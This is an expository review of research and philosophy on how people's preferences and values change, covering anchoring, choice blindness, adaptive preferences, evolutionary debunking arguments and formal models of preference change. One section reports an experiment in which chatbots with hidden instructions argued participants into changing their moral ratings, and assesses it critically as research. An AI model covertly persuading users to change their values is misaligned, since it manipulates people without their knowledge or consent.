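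Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 reasonable for a rare one. If her digits are 25 and she accepts $25 for the ordinary bottle, then to be consistent she must value the rare one at more than $25. Her later answers follow sensibly from a first answer that was partly arbitrary. An economist who saw only her purchases would find them orderly and might wrongly infer that she had a settled valuation before she was asked.

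To rule out ignorance of the product as the cause, the researchers played students an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Students who had first considered a payment of 50 cents later asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and their answers did not converge over nine rounds of practice. The researchers also had students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the group's starting number. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in groups that started from $1 and 8 cents in groups that started from 10 cents.

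Another result limits what these findings imply about values. In a version with higher payments, students also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Those with high social security digits demanded $5.76 on average and those with low digits $3.55, but the two groups ranked the noise about equally annoying. The digits had changed the price students put on their dislike but had no detectable effect on the dislike itself. Similarly, a survey that asks households what they would pay to protect a forest might get an unreliable figure even from people whose concern for the forest is fairly steady.

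Even the effect on prices has not replicated well. Collins's blog post *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes an attempt by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. In another large sample, an openly random price made no difference to how much people asked for a bottle of wine. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on how numbers sway people's judgements, found a large average effect, 0.83 standard deviations. But it reports smaller or no effects when the number is random or when people have an incentive to answer carefully, and both conditions applied to the business students.

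### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen and then asks why they chose it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which people picked their favourite jam and then, after the jams were secretly switched, justified picking a different one. According to the paper, people have little direct access to what drives their choices, so they infer their reasons from what they seem to have done, much as they would infer someone else's.

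The inference can change what they choose next. In a version with pairs of photographed faces, experimenters handed some participants the face they had rejected and asked them to explain why they preferred it. When the same pairs came up again, participants chose those faces more often than they otherwise would have, and they rated them as more attractive when shown each face alone. Chen and Risen's artefact would have worked in the opposite direction, because the participants' original choices suggested they liked these faces less. But people who fail to notice a swap may have had only a weak initial preference, so the result may not extend to choices they feel strongly about.

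Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick on moral opinions in 2012, using a paper questionnaire that reversed some of the statements after people had answered. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. In 2018, Strandberg and other colleagues did something similar with political opinions and repeated the questions a week later. Participants' answers had moved towards the false ones, and the shift was larger among people who had argued for the false answers.

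These experiments are much closer to values than the jam experiments. Still, a person who cares about both privacy and security may never have decided how to balance them in a particular law, and can sincerely defend either side. A false record of her answer could change her opinion of the law even though she still cares about both. A change that lasts a week could also be temporary, like much of the change in Kiley and Vaisey's surveys.

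### Five minutes with a chatbot

Experimenters can also try to change preferences through argument, without the trick. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

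For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for a stricter judgement if the first rating was below 5, for a more lenient one if it was above 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, which served as controls, a chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. Only 26 had received any arguments for a stricter judgement, because the rest had never given a low enough rating.

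| Condition | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argues for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift towards leniency was 0.83 standard deviations straight after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. The shift towards strictness was 1.58 at first and either 2.07 or 2.27 at follow-up (the paper gives both figures). Ratings in the control condition did not change significantly. The follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation in either persuasion condition, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time. The average ratings stayed on the same side of the midpoint, so people who began by condemning an act generally still condemned it.

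The design has a weakness much like the one in the free-choice experiments. Moral judgements vary when people simply repeat them, so someone who rates an act at 3 partly by chance will probably rate it higher next time, and someone who rates it at 8 partly by chance will probably rate it lower. The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, so chance and persuasion moved ratings in the same direction.

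Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control acts with high first ratings from those with low ones. Within the session, neither group of control ratings changed significantly, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but the control conversations never mentioned the acts, so simply thinking about an act for five minutes may account for part of the change. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings means that the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking.

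They also suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast influence from other people, since earlier research found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. The experiment cannot test this because it included no human persuader. It also does not firmly establish that participants were unaware of the persuasion. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but the paper does not report that they were asked directly whether either chatbot had tried to change their minds.

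It is more doubtful whether the conversations changed anyone's values, as the title claims. The researchers chose acts that people judge moderately immoral, so that ratings could move either way. They instructed the chatbot to raise points such as foreseeable harm when arguing for strictness, and pressure or missing information when arguing for leniency. A participant who comes to think that the teacher was under great strain may judge the teacher less harshly but still object to hitting children as much as before. The conversations also had a weak and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved.

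A change in values should carry over to cases the chatbot never discussed. Three of the eight acts involved favouritism: the manager's promotion, a judge hearing a friend's case and a player who passes the ball only to friends. If a conversation about the manager had made someone mind favouritism less, that person should also have become more lenient towards the judge and the player. Teng and colleagues do not report testing whether this happened.

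## Whether the origin of a value counts for or against it

A value that people hold by accident is not necessarily a mistake, and philosophers call rejecting a view merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Yet origins sometimes seem to matter. If a woman discovered that she values thrift only because a hypnotist made her value it last week, most people would expect her to trust that value less than if she had learned it from her grandparents. Several philosophers have tried to explain how such cases differ. Others have asked whether evolution, which influenced everyone's values, casts doubt on all those values.

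### Adapting to what one can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the story to argue against the form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster called such preferences adaptive. In a book also called *Sour Grapes*, he pointed out that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them and utilitarianism would give no guidance.

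The fox may only have acquired a false belief that the grapes are sour, which tasting them would correct. Someone who adapts more deeply might lose the fundamental preference for sweetness.

Elster thought some kinds of adjustment were unobjectionable. A singer who realises she will never reach the opera stage may deliberately throw herself into a local choir, which Elster called character planning. He had trouble saying how this differs from what the fox does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers several answers. The difference can't be that the singer acts consciously, because hunger makes people prefer food without any planning, and nobody thinks less of that preference. Nor can it be that she approves of her new preference. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife, brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no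 disobedient feelings. If she suppressed those feelings, she would approve of her preferences, but she would hardly be more autonomous.

Colburn argues that an adaptive preference has a cause the person cannot be aware of while it operates. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if it recognises that it thinks so only because it can't reach them, whereas the singer can say openly why she joined the choir. This suggests a test that also applies outside the fable, which is whether a preference would survive if the person learned what caused it.

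Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum extended the idea to people living in deprivation. Sen cited a survey from 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were in ill or indifferent health. The widows were more malnourished, but they had learned to expect little, so a government that allocated health care by complaints would have favoured the men. Sen and Nussbaum propose judging policies by people's capabilities, meaning real opportunities such as being well nourished, learning and taking part in politics, whether or not people are satisfied without them.

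In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum puts little weight on how a preference formed and considers it suspect when it is for something a person should not prefer. Most adults have given up childhood dreams of becoming a basketball star, often without noticing, and are no worse off. She also discusses videos that an Indian women's organisation used to show women that they had more options than they thought. People call the resulting change an improvement because the women came to want independence and self-respect, and nobody would call it one if the videos had taught them to stay indoors and accept beatings.

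Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) examines two objections to how Nussbaum decides which preferences are reliable. The first is that her reasoning is circular, because she wants the list of central capabilities to rest on agreement among people with reliable preferences, but counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. The second comes from Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that Nussbaum would have to say that disabled people who value their lives are merely coping with misfortune, which is insulting and may well be false.

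Begon replies that even when a preference is a good guide to someone's interests, it can be a bad guide to what society owes her. Serene Khader had pointed out that a widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be rational, because she cares more about them than herself or will need their support in old age. Her choice doesn't show that her mind is defective, but it doesn't justify giving her less health care. To decide whose views should shape the list of capabilities, Begon asks whether people had the opportunity they reject, not whether they value it. The views of a monk who chose poverty over a comfortable life would count, while those of a woman who never had the chance of comfort would not, although both want the same thing.

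Most disabled people's views count on this test, because deaf or blind people can exercise all the central capabilities if society accommodates them. Begon would still exclude the views of people whose condition itself removes a central capability, such as those with severe paralysis. This exclusion is hard to accept, since they know better than anyone whether a life without movement can go well.

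Other philosophers defend adaptation more directly. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that critics dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. The Stoics taught people to want only what was in their power, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, considers the case for adjusting desires in this way. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time and good from the standpoint of another. For example, a pianist who loses the use of a hand may come to love teaching. Before the injury she would have thought teaching a poor substitute for playing, but afterwards it may be the best thing in her life.

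### Choosing a life one cannot yet judge

The pianist did not choose her accident, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014) the philosopher L. A. Paul asked how anyone could rationally choose a change that large. Suppose Mira is deciding whether to have a first child. To compare the expected utility of her options, she needs a number for how good each outcome would be for her. Paul argues that much of the value of being a parent lies in what it is like, which Mira can't know until she is one, so she can't supply the number. Having the child will probably also change what she cares about, so even if she could supply it, she would not know whether to use her present values or her later ones.

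Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. Every friend who has accepted says that being a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand it. Their enthusiasm may show that a vampire's life is good, or only that becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires.

Critics reply that people can often judge an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul herself grants that nobody has to try being eaten by a shark to know it is bad. Elizabeth Harman argues that the testimony of others can tell us that an unfamiliar life would be good. Mira might read surveys of parents, talk to her sister and conclude that parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is higher than the value of a childless life, 3. Paul answers that averages may not fit Mira, and that if she simply deferred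 to them, she would give up deciding for herself what kind of life to lead. Better data would address the first point. The second is less convincing, since patients defer to averages when they choose a treatment and few of them feel they have lost authority over their lives.

Surveys of parents have a more serious weakness, which also applies to the vampire example. Harman has pointed out that a teenager who has a baby will probably be glad later that she did, because she will love that particular child. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she was right not to wait. For the same reason, people's satisfaction with values they have already acquired is weak evidence in favour of those values.

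The replies also leave open whether Mira should decide by her earlier or her later values if they conflict. Richard Pettigrew would give some weight to each. Paul suggests that Mira instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Curiosity may be a good enough reason for a choice about one's own life, but it is a poor reason when a bad outcome would be permanent and fall mainly on others.

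### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that people usually acquire values in a single leap. She writes about people like a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. It is hard to explain why the student listens. Her reason can't be only a good grade, because then she would have no reason to go on listening once the class ended, and it can't be that she already loves music for its own sake, because then she wouldn't need the class.

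Callard's solution is what she calls a proleptic reason, which rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The student suspects the music contains something she can't yet hear, and she treats her boredom as a shortcoming to overcome. Each concert teaches her a little more about what she is looking for. Someone like Mira may similarly have spent years looking after nieces and imagining a family before she decides. Callard therefore sees the change as a rational process, and thinks the person the student is becoming is best placed to judge it.

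The account fits learning an art or a profession well, but a sudden conversion less well. People who strive for something worthless are also a problem for it. A recruit to a violent sect may study its texts for months because he senses a truth he can't yet see, and his effort could feel just like the student's. To say that only the student is approaching a real value, we would need some other way of telling which values are real. Effort may even produce the liking that seems to be its reward. In experiments, people liked something somewhat more after choosing it, so the student's love of music may owe a little to her having chosen it.

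### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays on the ethics of AI design, distinguishes how a value changes from whether the new value is good. In an example that draws on Callard, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz until he loves it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same value, yet most people would object to Elsa's change. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She takes the term from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power and how it rules.

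Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it and can slow, stop or redirect it. A third character, Finley, is an in-between case by this standard. A video platform keeps recommending clips about jazz until Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to discover anything, and the platform's owners wanted viewers' attention more than they wanted to broaden anyone's tastes. The participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment are similar, since they agreed to talk with a chatbot but its instructions were hidden from them.

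Some changes that seem perfectly acceptable do badly on this standard:

- The children in the German mentoring trial became more willing to help and trust others, but they had not set out to. Parents and teachers constantly influence children who are too young to direct the process, and Ammann names parenting and education as cases that her account still has to deal with.
- An antidepressant can change what a patient cares about without going through her reasoning at all. Her consent seems to make this acceptable, yet she may not have foreseen the particular changes.
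- A man with an addiction may ask a clinic not to let him leave for a month. He gives up the power to stop in order to become the person he wants to be.

Ammann accepts that her standard of legitimacy rules out some good changes. It would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful overnight, because nobody affected could object or turn back. She would rather lose such changes than drop the standard and risk much worse ones.

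Like Elster's account, hers concerns only the process, so Nussbaum's objection applies. Daniel could work towards a taste for cruelty, and the process would be just as self-determined. A person must also already value something before they can determine their own values. Daniel's curiosity came from his genes, his upbringing and his friends, none of which he chose. At most, people can use some of the values they started with to revise others.

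### Evolution and moral realism

Sharon Street built an argument about the whole of ethics on this last point. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them, even after reflection. For a realist, slavery would still be wrong if everybody approved of it and always would. The argument of Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, runs as follows:

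1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the truth about value or that it is related.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our value judgements are probably wrong, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it is related, our ancestors must have survived partly because they could recognise truths about value, which is a poor scientific explanation.
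5. Realism is therefore unacceptable.

To support the first step, Street points to judgements found in nearly every culture, for example that we should protect our children and return favours. Creatures inclined to do the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have helped them. Street thinks selection acted on simple urges rather than opinions, and that people's considered judgements grew out of those urges. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have a different morality.

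Twin studies can neither confirm nor refute this step, because they measure why people differ. Street is explaining what nearly everyone shares.

For the third step, Street compares a realist who denies any relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. An obvious reply is that people can steer, since centuries of moral reflection have changed what evolution gave them. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgements against others, so if all of them are unreliable, the ones used for testing are unreliable too.

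The fourth step is to compare two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. One, which Street calls the tracking account, is that this judgement is true and recognising its truth helped our ancestors to reproduce. The other, the adaptive link account, is that ancestors who made the judgement looked after their children and so had more surviving descendants. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't need the judgement to be true. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders.

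The argument does not show that any particular judgement is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you learn that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that produces this belief. You have lost your reason for believing it, but it could still be true. (One species is in fact native there.)

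### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Others try to explain how our judgements could be roughly right even though evolution did not select them for being true. David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is generally good. Selection made people value what helps them survive, so if survival is good, many of their values will be correct without any extraordinary coincidence.

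Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, reasons in a similar way about the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to roughly correct judgements by making us enjoy certain things and think them good. If it is false, many of our judgements are mistaken, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that Street's argument raises no new problem for realists in either case.

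Street's side can object that Enoch and Skarsaune assume a value judgement of the kind in doubt. The recipient of the pill can't restore her confidence by reasoning that baobabs are native to Australia and so the pill must have been accurate. But she can look the matter up, whereas nobody can check all of our value judgements without relying on some of them. Realists add that we can't check our senses without using them, and we don't conclude that there is no physical world. The comparison only partly helps them, because a good explanation of eyesight includes the objects people see, while the adaptive link account doesn't include moral truths.

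The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a further reply, that the argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If that makes realism about moral reasons untenable, it should also make realism about reasons for belief untenable. What the evidence supports would then depend on our attitudes, which seems absurd to Street's critics. Street thinks the argument probably does apply to reasons for belief, and she is prepared to defend that conclusion.

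Realists' favourite example is pain, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that its badness depends on an attitude, because a sensation nobody minded would not be bad. Some patients given certain drugs do report feeling the same sensation without being bothered by it. But realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can agree that pain is bad partly because creatures dislike it. They only have to deny that anyone's judgment makes it bad.

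Some philosophers use evolution to challenge only some values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that it undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, which natural selection is unlikely to have favoured. People reason about bias in a similar way in daily life. The argument works only if impartial concern has a more reliable source, and Street would say that the reasoning behind that concern also began from evolved sympathies.

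Street notes that the problem isn't limited to Darwinian explanations. Any good causal explanation of our values in which their truth plays no part would raise it, including explanations based on parents, schools or political systems.

### What counts as an improvement

Street holds that even if her argument is right, values can improve as well as change. Her example of an anti-realist view that allows this is a form of constructivism, on which a value judgement is true for a person if they would still hold it in reflective equilibrium. This is the state in which a person's judgements, principles and factual beliefs all fit together. On this view, someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that opinion after comparing it with the rest of what he values. Giving it up would then be an improvement by the standard of his own values.

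Realists mean something stronger by improvement, namely that people's values have moved closer to truths that don't depend on what people value. A realist can say that the abolition of slavery came about as people recognised a wrong that had been there all along. A constructivist can say that many defenders of slavery already held principles about human dignity that condemned it, but that false beliefs and self-interest kept them from drawing that conclusion.

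Realists and constructivists disagree about people whose values are terrible but consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to torture others and whose values contain no conflict that reflection could expose. A realist can say that this Caligula is wrong. A constructivist like Street can condemn him by her own values and help to stop him, but she must accept that he is making no mistake by his own. Many philosophers find this a strong reason to reject her view.

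Realists and constructivists also disagree about whole societies. Suppose two communities reflect as well as anyone could and settle on opposite values. For a realist, at least one of them is wrong, and its members may never have reason to suspect it. For a constructivist, each may have improved as far as it can, and no neutral standard ranks one above the other. Both accept that a society can be content with its values and mistaken about them, but for the constructivist this is possible only if its members have more reflecting to do.

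When a person's fundamental preferences change, the anti-realist's standard for what is good for her changes too. Peter Railton's account, an ancestor of today's ideal-adviser theories, roughly identifies a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street imagines a woman, Ann, who at first would want a long life if fully informed, but later would not. On Railton's account, a long life is part of Ann's good before the change but not after it. She has lost something important by her earlier values, but nothing by her later ones. A realist can say that one of these verdicts is correct whatever Ann comes to want, but an anti-realist has to decide whether to judge by her earlier or later values.

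## Mathematical models of changing preferences

Philosophers who disagree about which changes of values are improvements can still ask when values will change and in what direction. Researchers build mathematical models to predict this for individuals, whose preferences may shift after an experience, and for populations, in which values spread or die out. A rigorous model has explicit inputs, predicts when and how preferences will change, and rules out some outcomes, so that observations could prove it wrong.

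The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose a woman buys boots in January and ice cream in July. A model that merely allows preferences to vary can explain each purchase by a new preference, but it could have explained her buying boots in July equally well. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) points out that assuming fixed preferences doesn't solve the problem, because they can also fit any series of choices after the event if they are made complicated enough. For example, she may always have preferred ice cream in hot weather and boots in cold. Tests of whether preferences are stable also have to assume that people choose consistently, because a contradictory pair of choices could come from either a change of mind or inconsistency.

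### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977) took the boldest approach to avoiding arbitrary changes of taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists treat tastes as constant over time and much the same in everyone, and look for changes in prices and incomes whenever behaviour changes.

The proposal relies on a distinction between what people buy and what they ultimately want. A music lover buys concert tickets but wants musical appreciation, which he produces from his time and his skill as a listener. Past listening builds that skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of capital. Suppose an hour of Leo's time is worth $20. As a beginner, he gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening, so a unit costs him $20. Ten years later he gets four units from an hour, so a unit costs $5. He now consumes more musical appreciation because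 it is cheaper for him to produce, although his taste for it has not changed. He may spend fewer or more hours listening. If he used to want 5 units a week and now wants 12, his listening falls from five hours to three, and if he now wants 30, it rises to seven and a half.

Heroin works the other way, because each dose reduces the pleasure that later doses give. Suppose a user first gets 10 units of euphoria from one dose, but only 5 after a year. Each unit now costs him twice as much. If he cuts back on euphoria only slightly, to 8 units, he needs 1.6 doses. He then uses 60% more heroin and gets 20% less euphoria, although he likes euphoria as much as before.

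Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it by wearing something new, others lose it unless they follow. This predicts that fashion will matter more for things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, so more for clothes than for car pistons, and more for furniture than for houses. They also argue that older people change their habits less after a permanent change in their surroundings because learning new skills takes effort and they have fewer years left to benefit. On this account, older adults' behaviour could be stable even if their attitudes had not settled in youth.

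Economists have tested some of these predictions. Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy applied a later version of the theory to American cigarette sales in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). In that version smokers look ahead, so they should smoke less today if they expect higher prices next year. The sales figures fitted this prediction. A permanent price rise of 10% reduced smoking by about 4% at first and 7.5% in the long run. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004) that the usual statistical method, when applied to total sales, also makes milk look addictive, so a good fit to such data is weak evidence for the theory.

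The more basic objection is that the theory moves the unexplained part instead of explaining it. Nobody can observe a stock of listening skill directly. If Leo's sister hears just as much music and never takes to it, one can always suppose that she failed to build up the skill, but then her failure needs explaining. Stigler and Becker themselves say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Moral values raise the same problem. If a man gives up meat for the sake of animals, one can always say that he wanted self-respect all along and came to think that eating meat is incompatible with it, but that doesn't explain why he came to think so. It is also quite plausible that heroin, which acts on the brain, changes what the user wants and not only the cost of getting it.

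Economists may also have kept to fixed tastes partly because they usually judge policies by how well people's preferences are satisfied. In *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker argues that if the economy itself shapes those preferences, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held on to the assumption so stubbornly. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, still calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics.

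### When a property becomes salient

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) model how preferences can change without new information about the options. In their model, a person ranks options only by the properties that matter to her at the time, which they call motivationally salient.

A variant of their own example has a diner choosing between a chocolate cake, which is sweet, an oat cake, which is healthy, and a pork pie, which is neither. Behind her choices is a ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call the weighing relation. Suppose hers is:

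sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither

To find out what she prefers, cross out the properties that are not salient and see where each option then comes in this ranking.

| Salient properties | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness | chocolate cake ≻ oat cake ∼ pork pie |
| Sweetness and health | oat cake ≻ chocolate cake ≻ pork pie |
| Health | oat cake ≻ chocolate cake ∼ pork pie |
| None | chocolate cake ∼ oat cake ∼ pork pie |

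When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the chocolate cake to the oat cake. If a gallstone attack then makes health salient too, her preference reverses. She already knew which cake was healthier, but this had not affected her choice.

Dietrich and List think that redescribing a change of preference as learning, for instance as the discovery of what illness feels like, works in some cases but not in general. A person who learns by the rules of probability must have given the relevant possibility some chance beforehand, but people are sometimes moved by things they had never considered. People also sometimes protect themselves from their own later preferences. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to become salient once he is inside. If all changes of preference came from information, he would not need this protection and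 could trust himself to choose well in the bar.

The model could explain any choice if one could name the salient properties afterwards. Dietrich and List therefore require further assumptions about which properties can be salient together, which circumstances make them salient, and how the person weighs them. Even one such assumption can make the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of them that an option can have or lack. The person can then rank options on no more than eight levels, so someone who ranked nine options without ties in a single situation would refute the assumption. Dietrich and List show only that such tests are possible, and don't compare the model's success with that of rival models.

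In Dietrich and List's model, the weighing relation never changes. The diner put health above sweetness even when she wasn't thinking about health, so her illness changed her preferences but not this ranking, which is closer to her values. This seems right for many changes. A musician who stops wanting fame may simply have stopped thinking about it. But if she thinks hard about fame and it no longer attracts her at all, the weighing has changed, and the model has no rule for that. Dietrich and List treat the weighing that underlies a person's preferences as fixed, much as Stigler and Becker treat the tastes that underlie her purchases as fixed.

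### What else must change, and whether anything will

Other models take a first change as given and work out what must change with it. Suppose Noor prefers novels to plays and plays to poems, and therefore novels to poems. After a memorable reading she comes to prefer poems to novels. If nothing else changed, her preferences would run in a circle. Leaving out ties, three consistent rankings put poems above novels:

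1. plays ≻ poems ≻ novels, which reverses two of her original three comparisons
2. poems ≻ novels ≻ plays, which also reverses two
3. poems ≻ plays ≻ novels, which reverses all three

Sven Ove Hansson's model, which he later developed with Till Grüne-Yanoff, selects the smallest change, which excludes the third ranking. Deciding between the other two requires specifying which of her preferences the experience has made more open to change. If the reading unsettled her opinion of poems but not of novels, poems move to the top, which gives the second ranking.

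Richard Bradley's models use probabilities and degrees of desirability, so they can represent both the migraine patient, who switches drugs because her beliefs have changed, and the musician, who stops caring about fame. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) describes one model that allows only for new information, a second that also allows for changes in prior beliefs, and a third that allows for changes in fundamental desires as well.

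Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's approach with Hansson's and argues that Bradley's is unrealistic and omits an important mechanism of change. Both approaches are better read as advice on staying consistent than as forecasts. Keeping changes small saves effort and makes long plans easier to carry out, but religious converts often change far more than consistency demands. Neither approach explains why the poems moved Noor or why the musician lost interest in fame.

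The commitment-based theory of preference change is meant to predict whether an experience will change a person's preferences. It gives each preference a level of commitment, which measures how hard it is to change, and each experience an intensity. An experience changes a person's preferences only if its intensity is greater than her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. If her preferences change, she adopts the ranking that means giving up the least commitment.

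Suppose Noor's commitment is 2 to preferring novels to plays, 4 to preferring plays to poems and 3 to preferring novels to poems. The total commitment she would have to overcome is 2 + 3 = 5 for the first ranking in the list and 4 + 3 = 7 for the second. A reading with an intensity of 6 is enough for the first, so she changes to it. Her friend has the same preferences but a commitment of 5 to preferring novels to poems. His smallest total is 2 + 5 = 7, so the same reading doesn't change his ranking.

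Commitment differs from strength of desire. People in love can want somebody desperately and forget them within a month, whereas hardly anything would reverse the mild preference most of us have for £101 over £100. This distinction matters for values because people might feel strongly about a value and still give it up easily. But the theory has no established way to measure commitment or intensity. If an experience counts as intense because it changed someone's mind, the central prediction becomes true by definition. How pleasant or unpleasant the experience was might serve as an independent measure of intensity, but a quiet conversation can change a person's mind when a violent shock does not.

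Some theories do not assume a fixed core. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues model people who adopt worldviews that then shape how they judge their experiences. Someone facing years in a dull job might choose to see ambition as unimportant, depending partly on how much weight she gives her future worldview compared with her present one. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) takes up the same theory. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and does not start from a utility function. It treats a preference as the response that a person's memories and present situation make most likely, so different early experiences can lead to different but equally consistent preferences. This allows for deep change, but forecasting it would require knowing a great deal about the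 person's memories.

Statisticians can also describe a change without explaining it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems influence each other's behaviour and preferences, mentions models in which political positions drift gradually and others in which preferences jump from one pattern to another. In 2002, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn used a gradual-drift model to estimate how US Supreme Court justices had moved between left and right since the 1950s. Such estimates can show that a justice's votes shifted, but a change in the justice's values, reading of the law or beliefs about society could produce the same shift.

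### How values pass between generations

Population models track the share of people who hold each value and leave out most of what goes on in a person's head. The best-known economic version, from Bisin and Verdier's *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), builds on earlier work in biology and anthropology.

Suppose everyone holds one of two values, a or b, and that a share q of adults hold a. Each parent has one child. Parents who hold a succeed in passing it on directly with probability da, and parents who hold b with probability db. A child whose parent doesn't succeed copies an adult picked at random, who holds a with probability q. A child of an a-parent therefore ends up with a with probability da + (1 − da)q, and a child of a b-parent with probability (1 − db)q. The share of a in the next generation is the average of these, weighted by the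 number of families of each kind:

next q = q[da + (1 − da)q] + (1 − q)(1 − db)q

This simplifies to:

next q = q + q(1 − q)(da − db)

The change in q depends on da and db only through their difference. If parents of both kinds are equally successful at passing on their value, the children who leave one value exactly replace those who leave the other, and q stays the same. For a given difference, change is fastest when the population is evenly divided, because q(1 − q) is then largest.

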